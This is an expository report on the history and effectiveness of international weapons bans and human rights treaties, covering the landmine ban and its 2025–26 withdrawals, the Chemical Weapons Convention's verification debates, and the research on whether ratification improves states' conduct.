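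Compliance among members is good but incomplete. Greece was due to destroy its stockpile by 2008 and Ukraine by 2010, but neither has finished. In July 2025 Thailand accused Cambodia, another member, of laying mines along their disputed border, which Cambodia denied. The treaty has no permanent inspection body, so most of what outsiders know about compliance comes from members' own reports and from the campaign. That was acceptable for mines, whose military value many governments doubted, but a state giving up something it valued highly would want better proof that its rivals were doing the same.

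Armed groups cannot join the treaty, and Landmine Monitor reports that they have laid mines in ten member states in recent years. In 2024, improvised mines caused 2,077 recorded casualties and factory-made antipersonnel mines caused 1,540.

### The same method for cluster munitions

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters small explosives over a wide area. Any that fail to explode behave much like landmines. In November 2006, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons again could not agree to negotiate a ban. Norway then followed Canada's example from ten years before and invited governments to a meeting in Oslo in February 2007, where 46 of them promised to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008. Negotiators adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin on 30 May 2008, and 94 states signed it that December. MAG (2026), a mine-clearance charity, says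 the mine ban inspired the convention.

The second treaty, which bans cluster munitions, took longer to agree and bring into force than the mine ban. Negotiators agreed its text fifteen months after the Oslo meeting, compared with eleven months for the mine ban. It entered into force on 1 August 2010, twenty months after it opened for signature, even though it needed only 30 ratifications and the mine ban had needed 40. It has roughly 50 fewer members, and the three great powers outside the mine ban are outside this treaty too. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States supplied some of Ukraine's.

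The repeat makes it less likely that the 1997 success was an accident of personalities and elections. But it is not an independent test, because many of the same campaigners and diplomats took part and followed a model that governments already knew. Both treaties also dealt with cheap weapons that most armies could replace, so neither shows that the method would work for a technology that governments regard as decisive.

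### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the mine ban, and Finland announced its own plan to leave two weeks later. A member can leave by notifying the United Nations, and it stops being bound six months later unless it is at war at that point. The last column below shows each country's place in the order in which states ratified or acceded, counted from the United Nations record.

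| State | Joined | Gave notice | Left | Order of joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 12 May 2004 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 142nd |
| Latvia | 1 July 2005 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 145th |
| Lithuania | 12 May 2003 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | 134th |
| Finland | 9 January 2012 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | 159th |
| Poland | 27 December 2012 | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 161st |

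The five states took more than nine and a half years to join, from the first to the last, and less than eight months to leave. The contrast is greater for Poland, which took fifteen years to ratify the treaty after signing it and six months to withdraw. Leaving is quicker partly because the rules demand less of a government that leaves. A government that joins has to change its laws, destroy its stocks and often retrain its army, whereas one that leaves only has to win a vote at home and wait for the withdrawal to take effect.

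Across the whole membership, states joined far faster than they have left. A hundred states ratified in under three years, while five, or 3% of the peak membership, have left in the 27 years since the treaty took effect. Lebanon joined in May 2026, which brought the total back up to 162. The exits also don't look much like a cascade in reverse. The states that left coordinated, but they all border Russia, and a common threat would have pushed each of them towards the same decision. A withdrawal by a state far from Russia would be better evidence that the example is spreading.

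All five joined late, after more than 130 others. States that join a norm late are more likely to have joined because staying out had become awkward, and states that join for that reason should be the first to leave when membership becomes a burden. Norway also borders Russia, but it helped lead the campaign, ratified 24th and has stayed. One comparison is not enough to prove the point, especially since Norway's border with Russia is short and remote. The states most exposed to Russia also had good military reasons both to join late and to leave early.

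The governments that left cite the "security situation in our region", as quoted in ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). Russia never accepted the ban and has used antipersonnel mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Ukraine's foreign ministry says this has created "an asymmetric advantage for the aggressor", according to a statement quoted by Global Rift. Small countries with long frontiers cannot station troops everywhere, and mines slow an attacker until reinforcements arrive. Defenders also lay antipersonnel mines among anti-tank mines to stop enemy engineers from clearing a path by hand. Military analysts cited in The Financial Express' *Landmine casualties hit 4 year high driven by conflicts in Syria Myanmar* say leaving the treaty could help Ukraine slow Russian advances.

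Supporters of the ban reply that mines keep doing harm after the military threat has passed. At the launch of Landmine Monitor (2025), its ban policy editor, Mark Hiznay, said that five states had renounced their obligations "in a matter of months", while clearing the land after any use could take decades. The mines would be on the departing states' own land, among their own citizens. The treaty also allows anti-vehicle mines and remotely detonated charges, so the case for leaving should rest on how much antipersonnel mines would add to a defence that already has those weapons. If members abandon the ban when they feel threatened, it restrains only states that had little use for the weapon.

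The war in Ukraine has weakened the campaign's original military argument against mines. The Red Cross study found that mines had not decided wars, but a government facing invasion may settle for a weapon that delays the attacker by only a few days. The states leaving the treaty have yet to show how much antipersonnel mines would add to the defences it already allowed. Even so, Euronews' *Nach Jahrzehnten des Verbots* (2026) reported in November 2026 that Europe was planning for antipersonnel mines again.

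Casualty figures come up in this debate, but they are weak evidence about the effects of the withdrawals. Mines and other explosive remnants killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Mørkt år for minerydding* (2026) gives 1,955 dead and 4,930 injured, with the fate of a few dozen unknown. At least 84% were civilians. Half the casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, and the first three withdrawals took effect only in the last week of the year. The figures reflect wars the treaty does not cover and explosives left from earlier fighting.

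Because Ukraine is at war, a notice of withdrawal would have no effect until the fighting ended. Instead, on 18 July 2025, it sent a notice declaring the treaty suspended from the day before (reproduced in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, *Convention on the Prohibition of the Use, Stockpiling, Production and Transfer*). The notice relies on the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers when states may suspend a treaty. Landmine Monitor calls the suspension unlawful and reports growing signs that Ukraine has used antipersonnel mines, though the scale is unclear.

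The other members discussed both problems at their annual meeting in December 2025. According to TRANSCEND Media Service's *Global Mine Ban Treaty Meeting Ends with Withdrawals by Five States*, they stressed that the treaty does "not allow" suspension and urged Ukraine to re-engage. Their legal argument is strong, because a promise that applies "under any circumstances" must cover war, when armies use mines. But they had no penalty to impose on Ukraine. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* records that many members also called on the five departing states to reconsider. All five still left on schedule.

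## Why did the chemical weapons ban take most of a century?

Governments agreed not to use poison gas decades before they were willing to give it up. A general treaty banned its use in 1925, but the Chemical Weapons Convention, which also bans making and keeping it, opened for signature only in 1993. Banning possession meant inspecting factories that also make chemicals for plastics and inks. The landmine campaign later went ahead without the great powers, but a ban on possessing chemical weapons needed the consent of the United States and the Soviet Union, which held the largest stockpiles.

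### A ban older than the weapon

The rule against poison in war predates modern chemistry. *Genesis and Historical Development*, from India's national authority for the convention (NACWC), dates the first international agreement to 1675, when France and the Holy Roman Empire renounced poisoned bullets. At The Hague in 1899, governments renounced projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas, before any army had such a weapon.

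*Norms and Deterrence* (Price and Tannenwald) argues that the taboo on gas owes much to luck. The delegates at The Hague accepted a ban on gas projectiles largely because they thought it unimportant. In 1915 Germany released chlorine from cylinders, which the ban did not strictly cover, and its enemies responded with gas of their own. Gas caused about 1.3 million casualties in the First World War, including 100,000 deaths, according to *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer, 1990).

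After the war, American and British chemical companies wanted protective tariffs, and the armies' gas departments wanted to avoid being shut down. Both exaggerated what gas would do in the next war, which frightened the public so badly that governments took up the idea of a ban. At the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, a panel of experts advised treating gas like any other weapon, but the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, pushed through a ban on its first use. Other delegations agreed because they thought the ban only repeated the Hague declaration and the peace treaty with Germany. The Washington treaty never took effect because France declined to ratify it for unrelated reasons, but diplomats reused its gas clause in Geneva three years later.

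The Geneva Protocol of June 1925 banned the use of chemical weapons as a fallback. The United States had proposed a ban on exporting them, but states without a chemical industry objected that this would favour those that had one. Many governments also rejected a ban on production. Some 40 states attached reservations when they joined, typically keeping the right to retaliate in kind, and some accepted the ban only towards other members. The protocol therefore amounted to a promise not to use gas first, and states could still make and store as much as they liked.

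The war had given people good reason to fear gas, so luck alone does not explain the ban. But neither does suffering, because artillery killed far more soldiers and no treaty banned it. The older rules gave governments a precedent they could reaffirm without seeming to concede anything new.

### Taboo, fear of retaliation or a poor weapon?

European armies did not use gas on the battlefield in the Second World War, although the Nazis used it in concentration camps, as the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) notes. According to Price and Tannenwald, most historians give three reasons for the armies' restraint: each side had threatened to retaliate, governments and the public abhorred gas, and the armies were unprepared to use it. Sceptics about norms think that fear of retaliation and the weapon's limited value are enough to explain it.

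The history of gas attacks supports the sceptics, because none of the victims had a comparable arsenal when the attacks began. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan in China from 1937, Iraq against Iran and Iraqi Kurds in the 1980s, and Syria against its own people.

Price and Tannenwald reply that nobody used gas in wars such as the Spanish Civil War, the Korean War and France's war in Algeria, even though the enemy could not have answered in kind. They add that the United States did not use it against Japanese troops in the caves of the Pacific islands, where it would have been very effective. The Pacific example is weaker, because Japan had gas and was using it in China, so retaliation was at least conceivable. They also cite the Soviet war in Afghanistan, but the United States accused Soviet forces of using chemical weapons there, and UN investigators, who could not enter the country,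 reached no firm conclusion.

The evidence on gas's military value is mixed. Wind can carry gas the wrong way, and masks and suits give good protection. Bernauer mentions that senior German officers feared gas would slow their advance. But other military staffs judged it useful. Price and Tannenwald argue that legal and moral opposition helped keep armies from adopting gas as a standard weapon. If so, armies were unprepared for gas warfare partly because of the norm. Price and Tannenwald also ask why leaders should have dreaded gas more than firebombing, which was just as horrible.

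The norm is probably the best explanation for why governments treated gas as a separate kind of weapon, but it is harder to say why they used it where they did. The Hague declaration applied only to wars between its members, and Italy argued that Ethiopia did not deserve the rank of a civilised nation. On this account, the norm mainly protected states that regarded each other as civilised. But those states were also the best able to retaliate, so either the norm or fear of retaliation could explain the pattern of attacks.

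The reasons governments gave for their conduct, which Finnemore and Sikkink suggest examining, are better evidence that the norm grew stronger. In the First World War, Germany argued openly that gas was no crueller than shellfire. During the US Senate's debate on the Geneva Protocol, Senator David Reed said it was kinder to blind an enemy for an hour than to blow him up. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of its war with Iran, and then pleaded self-defence without claiming that gas was humane. In *Rules of Engagement*, from the American history radio programme BackStory, Price adds that non-use strengthened the taboo over time, because people never became used to pictures of civilians choking on gas as they did to pictures of bombing.

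Iraq denied using chemical weapons but kept using them, and other governments were slow to respond. UN experts confirmed in 1984 that someone had used mustard gas on the battlefield, but they did not name Iraq. The Security Council did not threaten measures against any further use until August 1988, months after Iraqi forces had gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja. By then, according to UNODA, about 25 states had been developing chemical weapons.

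### Why possession was harder to ban

Talks on banning the possession of chemical weapons began in 1968, in the Geneva committee that became the Conference on Disarmament. Governments banned biological weapons separately in 1972, with hardly any inspection, because most armies doubted their value. Gas had been effective in war, so Western governments wanted proof that everyone had given it up.

Negotiators first had to decide what counted as a chemical weapon. Phosgene killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Thiodiglycol is used in inks, but a single reaction can turn it into mustard gas. A simple list of banned substances would have severely disrupted ordinary industry and missed any poison invented later. Limits on AI training would raise a similar problem, since data centres also do ordinary work.

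The negotiators adopted what *The Chemical Weapons Convention was a long time in the making* (Walker, 2022) calls the general purpose criterion. A toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner holds it for a permitted purpose, in a type and quantity that fit that purpose. The rule covers poisons that nobody has discovered yet, but inspectors cannot observe an owner's purpose. The convention therefore also lists chemicals in schedules, which determine what inspectors check without changing the scope of the ban. The schedules grew out of a 1985 Swedish proposal to sort chemicals by risk. The Soviet bloc had wanted to end commercial production of a whole family of compounds used in nerve agents, but Western governments thought this would burden industry too much.

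Inspecting private companies also raised a legal problem. A US draft treaty of 1984 barred states from refusing short-notice inspections of government facilities but let them refuse inspections of private ones, because the US Constitution restricts searches of private property. The Soviet state owned its factories, so the draft would have exposed Soviet industry to inspection more than American industry. In 1986 the United States extended the mandatory inspections to private suppliers to governments, but this did not satisfy the Soviet Union.

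Companies feared losing trade secrets to inspectors. The main American trade association still backed the treaty in October 1987, provided that it protected confidential information. Many governments then ran trial inspections at their own plants. At a conference in Canberra in September 1989, representatives of the world's chemical industry jointly promised to work for a ban. The companies' hesitation cannot explain most of the delay because, as Bernauer notes, the industry took little interest until 1986 or 1987, when a treaty suddenly seemed possible.

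The longest dispute was between the United States and the Soviet Union, over inspections. The Soviet Union wanted each state to police itself, with outside inspections only if the state agreed, whereas the United States insisted on compulsory inspections. The two governments held private talks from 1976 to 1980 but suspended them when relations worsened. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted inspectors at sites where states destroyed their weapons. In August 1987 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted inspections anywhere, at short notice and without a right of refusal.

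The chief American negotiator, Allen Holmes, did not believe the offer at first. In an oral history published by ADST, an archive of American diplomats' recollections, he recalls Secretary of State George Shultz asking whether Americans could search a suspected laboratory inside the Kremlin, and Shevardnadze saying they could. Holmes changed his mind only after reading a speech in which Shevardnadze attacked the "barbarism" of Soviet officials who still wanted chemical weapons. Bernauer attributes the shift mainly to political change inside the Soviet bloc. Inspection methods had not suddenly improved, though a British proposal had made the shift easier by offering alternatives to full access.

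Better information began to arrive in October 1987, when the Soviet Union showed foreign diplomats examples of its chemical weapons. It soon declared a stockpile of no more than 50,000 tons, far below NATO estimates that had run to 300,000 tons or more. By the end of 1989 the United States had reportedly cut its own estimate to about 50,000 tons. Western governments may have been arming for years against a stockpile several times larger than the real one.

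Agreement on the text still took five more years. The United States began assembling a new type of chemical shell in December 1987, and in 1989 it considered asking for permission to keep producing weapons after the treaty took effect. Some Arab governments refused to renounce gas as long as Israel kept nuclear weapons. The negotiators adopted the text in September 1992, and 130 states signed it within two days after it opened for signature in January 1993.

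### Declarations and challenge inspections

Within 30 days of joining, a state must declare any chemical weapons it has, where they are, and any factories that made them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) check the declaration against what they find and watch the weapons being destroyed. Members also declare relevant civilian plants every year. As NACWC's *Fundamental Provisions* explains, the treaty's lists of chemicals, called schedules, reflect how toxic a chemical is, whether armies have used it and how much industry needs it. Inspectors can also visit some plants that make unlisted organic chemicals.

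Routine inspections cover only the sites a state has declared. To check undeclared sites, any member can demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop a frivolous request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The inspected state may cover sensitive equipment and negotiate what inspectors see inside the site, so the final rules are softer than the American draft. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, probably partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and help a state that had hidden its weapons well.

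The convention needed 65 ratifications, about a third of all states, and received the 65th in October 1996. It entered into force on 29 April 1997 with 87 members. By July 2023 it had 193, and only four states had not joined. That month the United States destroyed the last weapon in any declared stockpile, and OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed under its supervision at 72,304 tonnes. Destroying the American stockpile had taken more than 30 years, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster.

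### How much of the delay was due to verification?

UNODA says that negotiations lasted 12 years, which fits a start in 1980, when the Geneva conference set up a special working group. Walker says they lasted about 20, counting from the biological weapons treaty of 1972. Negotiators agreed on the text 93 years after the Hague declaration, and the ban entered into force 98 years after it. The table divides those 98 years by the main obstacle in each period.

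| Period | Years | Main obstacle to a full ban |
|---|---|---|
| 1899–1925 | 26 | Persuading governments to renounce use, with a world war in between |
| 1925–1968 | 43 | Governments wanted gas for retaliation, and after 1945 paid the issue little attention |
| 1968–1987 | 19 | Dispute over compulsory inspections |
| 1987–1992 | 5 | Detailed inspection rules and remaining political conditions |
| 1992–1997 | 5 | Ratification and setting up the inspectorate |

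On this rough count, persuasion took about 69 years and agreeing on verification took 24. The second figure may be too high. Bernauer is sceptical of the official arguments about inspection, because military leaders who valued chemical weapons were reluctant to give them up under any inspection rules. A government that wanted to keep its stockpile could demand inspections it expected its rival to refuse, or refuse inspections it could have tolerated.

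Persuasion and verification delayed the ban for different reasons. War, public fear and precedent could change what governments thought of gas. But verification required the United States and the Soviet Union to open their territory to each other, and they could still refuse no matter how many countries joined the Geneva Protocol. Once both accepted inspections, negotiators finished rules for the entire chemical industry in only five years, helped by a joint draft they had been working on since 1984.

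### Syria and the nerve agent poisonings

Syria joined the convention faster than almost any government could have joined willingly. On 21 August 2013, a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, observes that the attack prompted foreign governments to act, which more than 100,000 earlier deaths in the war had not done. The United States threatened air strikes, Russia proposed disarmament instead, and Syria joined on 14 September, 24 days after the attack. It then gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals.

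That October, Price (2013) argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo, since both sides in the war denied using gas. He was right about what governments felt able to admit, but Syria's government kept some weapons hidden, and its forces went on to use sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on any schedule because industry uses so much of it, but using it as a weapon is still banned under the general purpose criterion.

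Other governments responded unevenly. The United States bombed Syrian targets in 2017, and again with Britain and France in 2018. Russia used its Security Council veto in 2017 to end a UN-backed inquiry into who was responsible. Members of the convention, who can decide by majority vote, then created an OPCW team to identify the attackers, and it blamed Syrian forces. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty that no member had faced before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). Reuters' *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026) describes the penalty as "largely symbolic".

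Inspectors reached Syria's hidden sites only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024 and the new government let them in. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs in August. In November, Shatta (2026) reported for Syria's state news agency, in *La Syrie démantèle l'héritage des armes chimiques*, that the first missile had also been destroyed. The 2023 milestone therefore covered only declared stockpiles. Members restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, in a decision sponsored by 66 states (Eyon, 2026, *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support*).

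Russia has faced milder consequences within the OPCW. Walker, a former head of the British foreign ministry's arms control research unit, holds it responsible for using novichok, a type of nerve agent, to try to kill the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Russia in 2020. Russia denies both attacks. Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats after the attack on Skripal. The convention's members added novichoks to its schedules in 2019 but did not suspend Russia's voting rights over either poisoning.

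## Do states obey human rights treaties as readily as they join them?

States join human rights treaties more readily than they obey them. Large numbers have joined, but many of them have kept breaking the rules they accepted. *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* reports that 81% of states violated the UN convention against torture in the year they ratified it. Researchers still disagree about how much the treaties improve states' conduct later.

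In a human rights treaty, a government promises to treat its own residents decently. Joining is easy because, unlike with chemical weapons, no rival has to act first. But no foreign state loses security when a government breaks the promise, so few have a strong reason to enforce it. Each treaty has a committee of experts that reads governments' reports and publishes comments. The committee cannot send inspectors without the government's consent, and it cannot impose penalties.

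### How fast states joined

Each interval in the table starts on the date the UN General Assembly adopted the text. The last column shows when a treaty reached 174 parties, equal to 90% of today's UN membership.

| Treaty | Text agreed | Ratifications needed | Entry into force | 65 parties | 174 parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant on civil and political rights | December 1966 | 35 | 9 years 3 months | 13 years 11 months | 57 years 2 months |
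| Women's convention | December 1979 | 20 | 1 year 9 months | 5 years 1 month | 23 years 6 months |
| Torture convention | December 1984 | 20 | 2 years 7 months | 7 years 3 months | 39 years 3 months |
| Children's convention | November 1989 | 20 | 9 months | 1 year 1 month | 5 years 5 months |

The intervals are calculated from ratification dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's entries for the *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, the *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) and the *Convention against torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*. Most of the dates for the women's convention come from the United Nations' *Reservations, Declarations, Notifications and Objections* (1989).

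The children's convention reached 65 parties faster than the landmine ban did. It now has 196 parties, including a few that are not UN members, and the United States is the only UN member that is not a party. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) has 175 parties, according to the NUS Centre for International Law. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it.

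Using 65 parties throughout makes the covenant look slower than it was, since 65 states were about four in ten UN members in 1980. Counting from the agreed text understates how long all four treaties took, because it leaves out negotiations, which began in the late 1940s for the covenant and in 1979 for the children's convention. The covenant's higher entry requirement explains only a little of its slow start. Its 20th ratification came in October 1973, so it would have taken seven years to enter into force even if it had needed only 20, as the later treaties did.

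The end of the Cold War helped all four treaties gain parties. The covenant gained 28 parties from 1981 to 1990 and 34 in the next three years. Eleven of those 34 were newly independent states, such as Latvia and Croatia. Estonia and Israel each joined all four treaties on a single day in October 1991. The four records are therefore not independent tests of how fast a norm can spread, because one political upheaval, or one decision in a foreign ministry, could add a party to all of them.

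### Why governments join

In 2008, the sociologists Christine Min Wotipka and Francisco Ramirez used event-history models to study when states ratified the women's convention. They found that a state became more likely to ratify as more states in its region did, and around the time of the UN's world conferences on women.

The dates of signature and ratification fit the finding about conferences. Dozens of states signed the women's convention on 17 July 1980, during the Copenhagen conference. Ten states ratified it in June and July 1985, around the opening of the Nairobi conference, compared with eleven in the whole of 1984. The children's convention got a similar boost from the World Summit for Children in New York. On the summit's second day, 30 September 1990, 14 states signed the convention and three ratified it. A conference gives ministers a deadline and an audience, though some of these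 governments would presumably have ratified a year or two later anyway.

When governments follow their neighbours in ratifying a treaty, they may have learned from them that it is harmless or useful. The political scientist Beth Simmons suspects that in many cases, governments with no intention of complying ratify when their neighbours do because staying out alone would draw attention to their records.

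Material rewards seem to matter less. Researchers looked for cases where donors rewarded poor countries with aid or trade deals for ratifying, and found very little sign of them. Governments may still have ratified in the hope of rewards they didn't receive.

The expected consequences of joining matter more, and they depend on domestic politics. Hathaway's *The Cost of Commitment*, which covers 166 countries over forty years, separates democracies from other states. A democracy with a poor record has reason to hesitate because its courts, press and voters may hold it to the treaty, while a dictatorship with such a record has much less to fear. Syria, Libya, Bulgaria and Iraq were among the first ten parties to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Britain ratified it in 1976, and the United States only in 1992.

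Hafner-Burton, Mansfield and Pevehouse argue that new democracies seek out demanding human rights institutions because joining them shows that their reforms are serious, while dictatorships and established democracies have less reason to join. A new democracy that accepts a foreign court's authority constrains any general who might later seize power. UN treaties demand much less than such courts do, so even a government that tortures can easily ratify one, and ratification is a weaker sign of serious reform.

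### Reservations

A state can also make joining a treaty less demanding by attaching reservations to its ratification. By September 1989, about 40 of the nearly 100 parties to the women's convention had attached reservations or declarations. Many of these concerned only a clause that sends disputes to arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Others were narrow, such as those that let Belgium keep its rule that only men could reign and let Australia keep women out of combat.

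A few reservations applied to the treaty's central obligation, in Article 2, to change laws that discriminate against women. Bangladesh did not accept Article 2 as binding because it conflicted with Sharia law. Egypt promised to comply on condition that doing so "does not run counter to the Islamic Sharia". The table above counts both countries as parties, just as it counts Sweden, which ratified first and objected to both reservations.

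Objections to reservations have little practical force. When Bangladesh joined the torture convention in 1998, it said it would apply the duty to compensate victims in line with its existing laws. Finland objected that this left unclear how far Bangladesh was committed, and that a state cannot use its own law to excuse breaking a treaty. France, Spain and Sweden objected too. But Finland, France and Spain added that the convention would still apply between them and Bangladesh, because they preferred a party with a doubtful reservation to a state outside the treaty.

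That choice makes some sense, since governments do withdraw reservations. Afghanistan refused in 1987 to let the torture committee investigate it on the committee's own initiative, and withdrew that refusal in 2018. Some declarations add to a state's duties, for instance by letting victims complain directly to the committee. Counting reservations and declarations is therefore of little use without reading them.

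### What happened after ratification

Oona Hathaway, an American legal scholar, opened the modern debate with *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), which compared the records of 166 countries over nearly forty years on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and women's political representation. Countries that had ratified a treaty generally had better records than those that had not. But once she allowed for other influences on their conduct, ratification was quite often associated with a worse record than expected, though full democracies did better. Her explanation was that ratifying wins a government credit for good intentions, which can relieve the pressure on it to change.

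Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, using data on government repression from 1976 to 1999. They concluded that governments often ratified as "window dressing" and some then behaved worse. They also found that countries treated people better when their citizens had more links to international non-governmental organisations, a benefit that did not come from ratification itself. On this view, the treaties helped establish a worldwide standard that activists could use against any government. In *Justice Lost!* (2007), they looked at the most repressive states and found no improvement even long after those states had joined.

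Some of the starkest figures are for the torture convention, which 83% of states violated in an average year between 1987 and 2004, 42% of them systematically. Among democracies the figures were 77% and 30%. This is strong evidence of widespread disobedience, but it doesn't show whether the convention failed, because nobody knows how much torture there would have been without it.

Simmons is more hopeful in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009). Her statistics and case studies indicate that ratification improves conduct on average, mainly because the people who stand to gain from a treaty use it to press their governments. Ratification puts a subject on the national agenda, gives lawyers something to cite in court and gives protesters a promise to quote. The improvement was greatest in the large group of countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable dictatorships, where people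 have both a reason to use a treaty and some chance of succeeding. In a stable democracy most of the rights are already secure, and in a stable dictatorship judges and protesters can achieve little.

### Why the studies disagree

States choose whether to ratify, and the reasons for their choice also affect how they behave. Suppose 100 states are each scored on how badly they treat their people. Without a treaty, 50 calm states would score 2 and 50 troubled states would score 8, and joining would lower any state's score by 1.

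The treaty's true effect is the same in both of the following cases. If 40 calm states and 10 troubled ones join, members' abuse scores average 2.2 and outsiders' 6.8, so the treaty appears to have cut abuse by 4.6 points. If 10 calm states and 40 troubled ones join instead, members average 5.8 and outsiders 3.2, so the treaty appears to have increased abuse by 2.6 points.

Researchers can correct for measurable differences between states, such as wealth, war and elections, but a government's intentions are hard to measure. A new president who means to stop torture may ratify the convention and sack the police chief in the same month, and the sacking then looks like an effect of the treaty. The bias can also make treaties look less effective than they are. The political scientist James Vreeland argued in 2008 that dictatorships with several legal parties torture more than those with none,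 because they have more opponents to frighten, and also face more domestic pressure to join the convention.

Yonatan Lupu (2013) addressed the problem by estimating how inclined each state was to join treaties, based on its whole record of joining them, and then comparing states with similar inclinations. He found that the women's convention had improved women's rights, but found no such effect for the covenant or the torture convention. One possible reason is that a law on equal pay or inheritance is public and easy to check, while torture is usually hidden.

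The way abuse is measured can also distort the results. Most of the early studies relied on scores that researchers assign after reading the yearly reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department. *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (Fariss 2014) argues that the monitors writing these reports became stricter, looking harder for abuse, searching in more places and classifying more acts as abuse. A country could therefore treat prisoners slightly better every year and keep the same score. Because ratifications were rising over the same decades, stricter reporting could make the treaties look useless or even harmful.

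Fariss built a statistical model in which the standard behind these scores could shift from year to year. He anchored it with records of events such as mass killings, which historians revise as evidence emerges. On the corrected measure, respect for human rights had improved, and states that had ratified the torture convention behaved better than those that had not. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replied in 2018 that the improvement depends heavily on those records. The decline in mass killings does not prove that police beat fewer suspects. Fariss's correction undermines the claim that ratification makes governments behave worse, but it cannot show that the torture convention caused the better conduct, because it does not account for which states chose to ratify.

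The widest review, *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), covered treaties of every kind and found that only those on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Steven Hoffman, writing for Democracy Without Borders, says his team searched 24,096 records for the review and found 224 studies that measured treaties' effects in numbers. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman suggest that enforcement mechanisms could make treaties in other fields more effective.

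Trade may be the exception because breaking a trade agreement harms a foreign partner, who can retaliate. Trade flows are also far easier to count than police beatings, so researchers are more likely to detect an effect. The review has the same weaknesses as the studies it combines, including the selection problem, and an average across many fields can hide a treaty that worked. Its general finding is still a fair starting assumption for a new treaty without enforcement.

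Hoffman's team also found that ratification was associated with much smaller effects than signature, and entry into force with none. The team takes this as a sign that treaties work more through social pressure than through law. That fits awkwardly with Simmons's account, in which courts and litigation matter. But governments often sign when they are already changing their policies, so earlier decisions may explain some of the apparent effect of signing.

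### How an insincere promise can become a lever

Czechoslovakia's communist government ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 23 December 1975, providing the 35th ratification needed to bring it into force. A year later, about 240 citizens, including the playwright Václav Havel, issued Charter 77, a manifesto that listed the rights in the covenant and described how the government was violating them. The police harassed and jailed signatories, but the government had printed the covenant in its own register of laws, so it could hardly call the manifesto foreign propaganda.

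Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink built a general theory from such cases in *The Power of Human Rights* (1999). Risse reprints the book's opening chapter in *Domestic Politics and Norm Diffusion in International Relations*. The theory, called the "spiral model", has five phases. In the first, a government represses its opponents and few foreigners notice. In the second, local activists pass evidence to groups abroad, and the government denies that its conduct is anyone else's business. In the third, as pressure grows, it makes tactical concessions, such as freeing a few prisoners or signing a treaty. These encourage opponents at home, who start to demand that the government do what it has said. In the fourth, the government accepts the norm as valid, ratifies the treaties and changes its laws, but abuses continue. Its conduct matches the rules only in the fifth phase.

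The model explains how a promise made for show can have consequences, but a government can stop at any phase. Tunisia ratified the torture convention in September 1988, less than a year after Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power, and his police tortured prisoners until he lost power in 2011. Even in Czechoslovakia, communist rule lasted almost thirteen years after Charter 77 and collapsed only when the Soviet Union stopped supporting its allies.

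In a second volume in 2013, Risse, Ropp and Sikkink set out when the later phases are likely. A government must care about its reputation or depend on outsiders for money or security. It must also control the people who commit the abuses, such as militias. Democracies are more likely than dictatorships to comply with their commitments. A powerful state that feels secure at home can ignore the pressure for decades, so under this model the states that matter most to many norms are the least likely to comply.

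Sikkink's "justice cascade" concerns punishment. For most of history, officials who ordered torture or murder could expect exile at worst. Greece tried members of its military junta in 1975 and Argentina did the same in 1985, and prosecutions of former officials then spread through Latin America and beyond. The torture convention helped prosecutors by obliging its members to try or extradite suspected torturers found on their territory.

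The government of Chile's dictator, Augusto Pinochet, ratified the UN Convention against Torture on 30 September 1988, days before a referendum on his rule. Ten years later, British police arrested him in London at the request of a Spanish judge. Britain's highest court ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after 8 December 1988, when Britain ratified the convention and it bound all three countries. The British government sent him home in 2000 on health grounds, and he died in 2006 before any court had convicted him. Ratification probably changed nothing in Chile's prisons at the time, but it helped to keep Pinochet under arrest a decade later.

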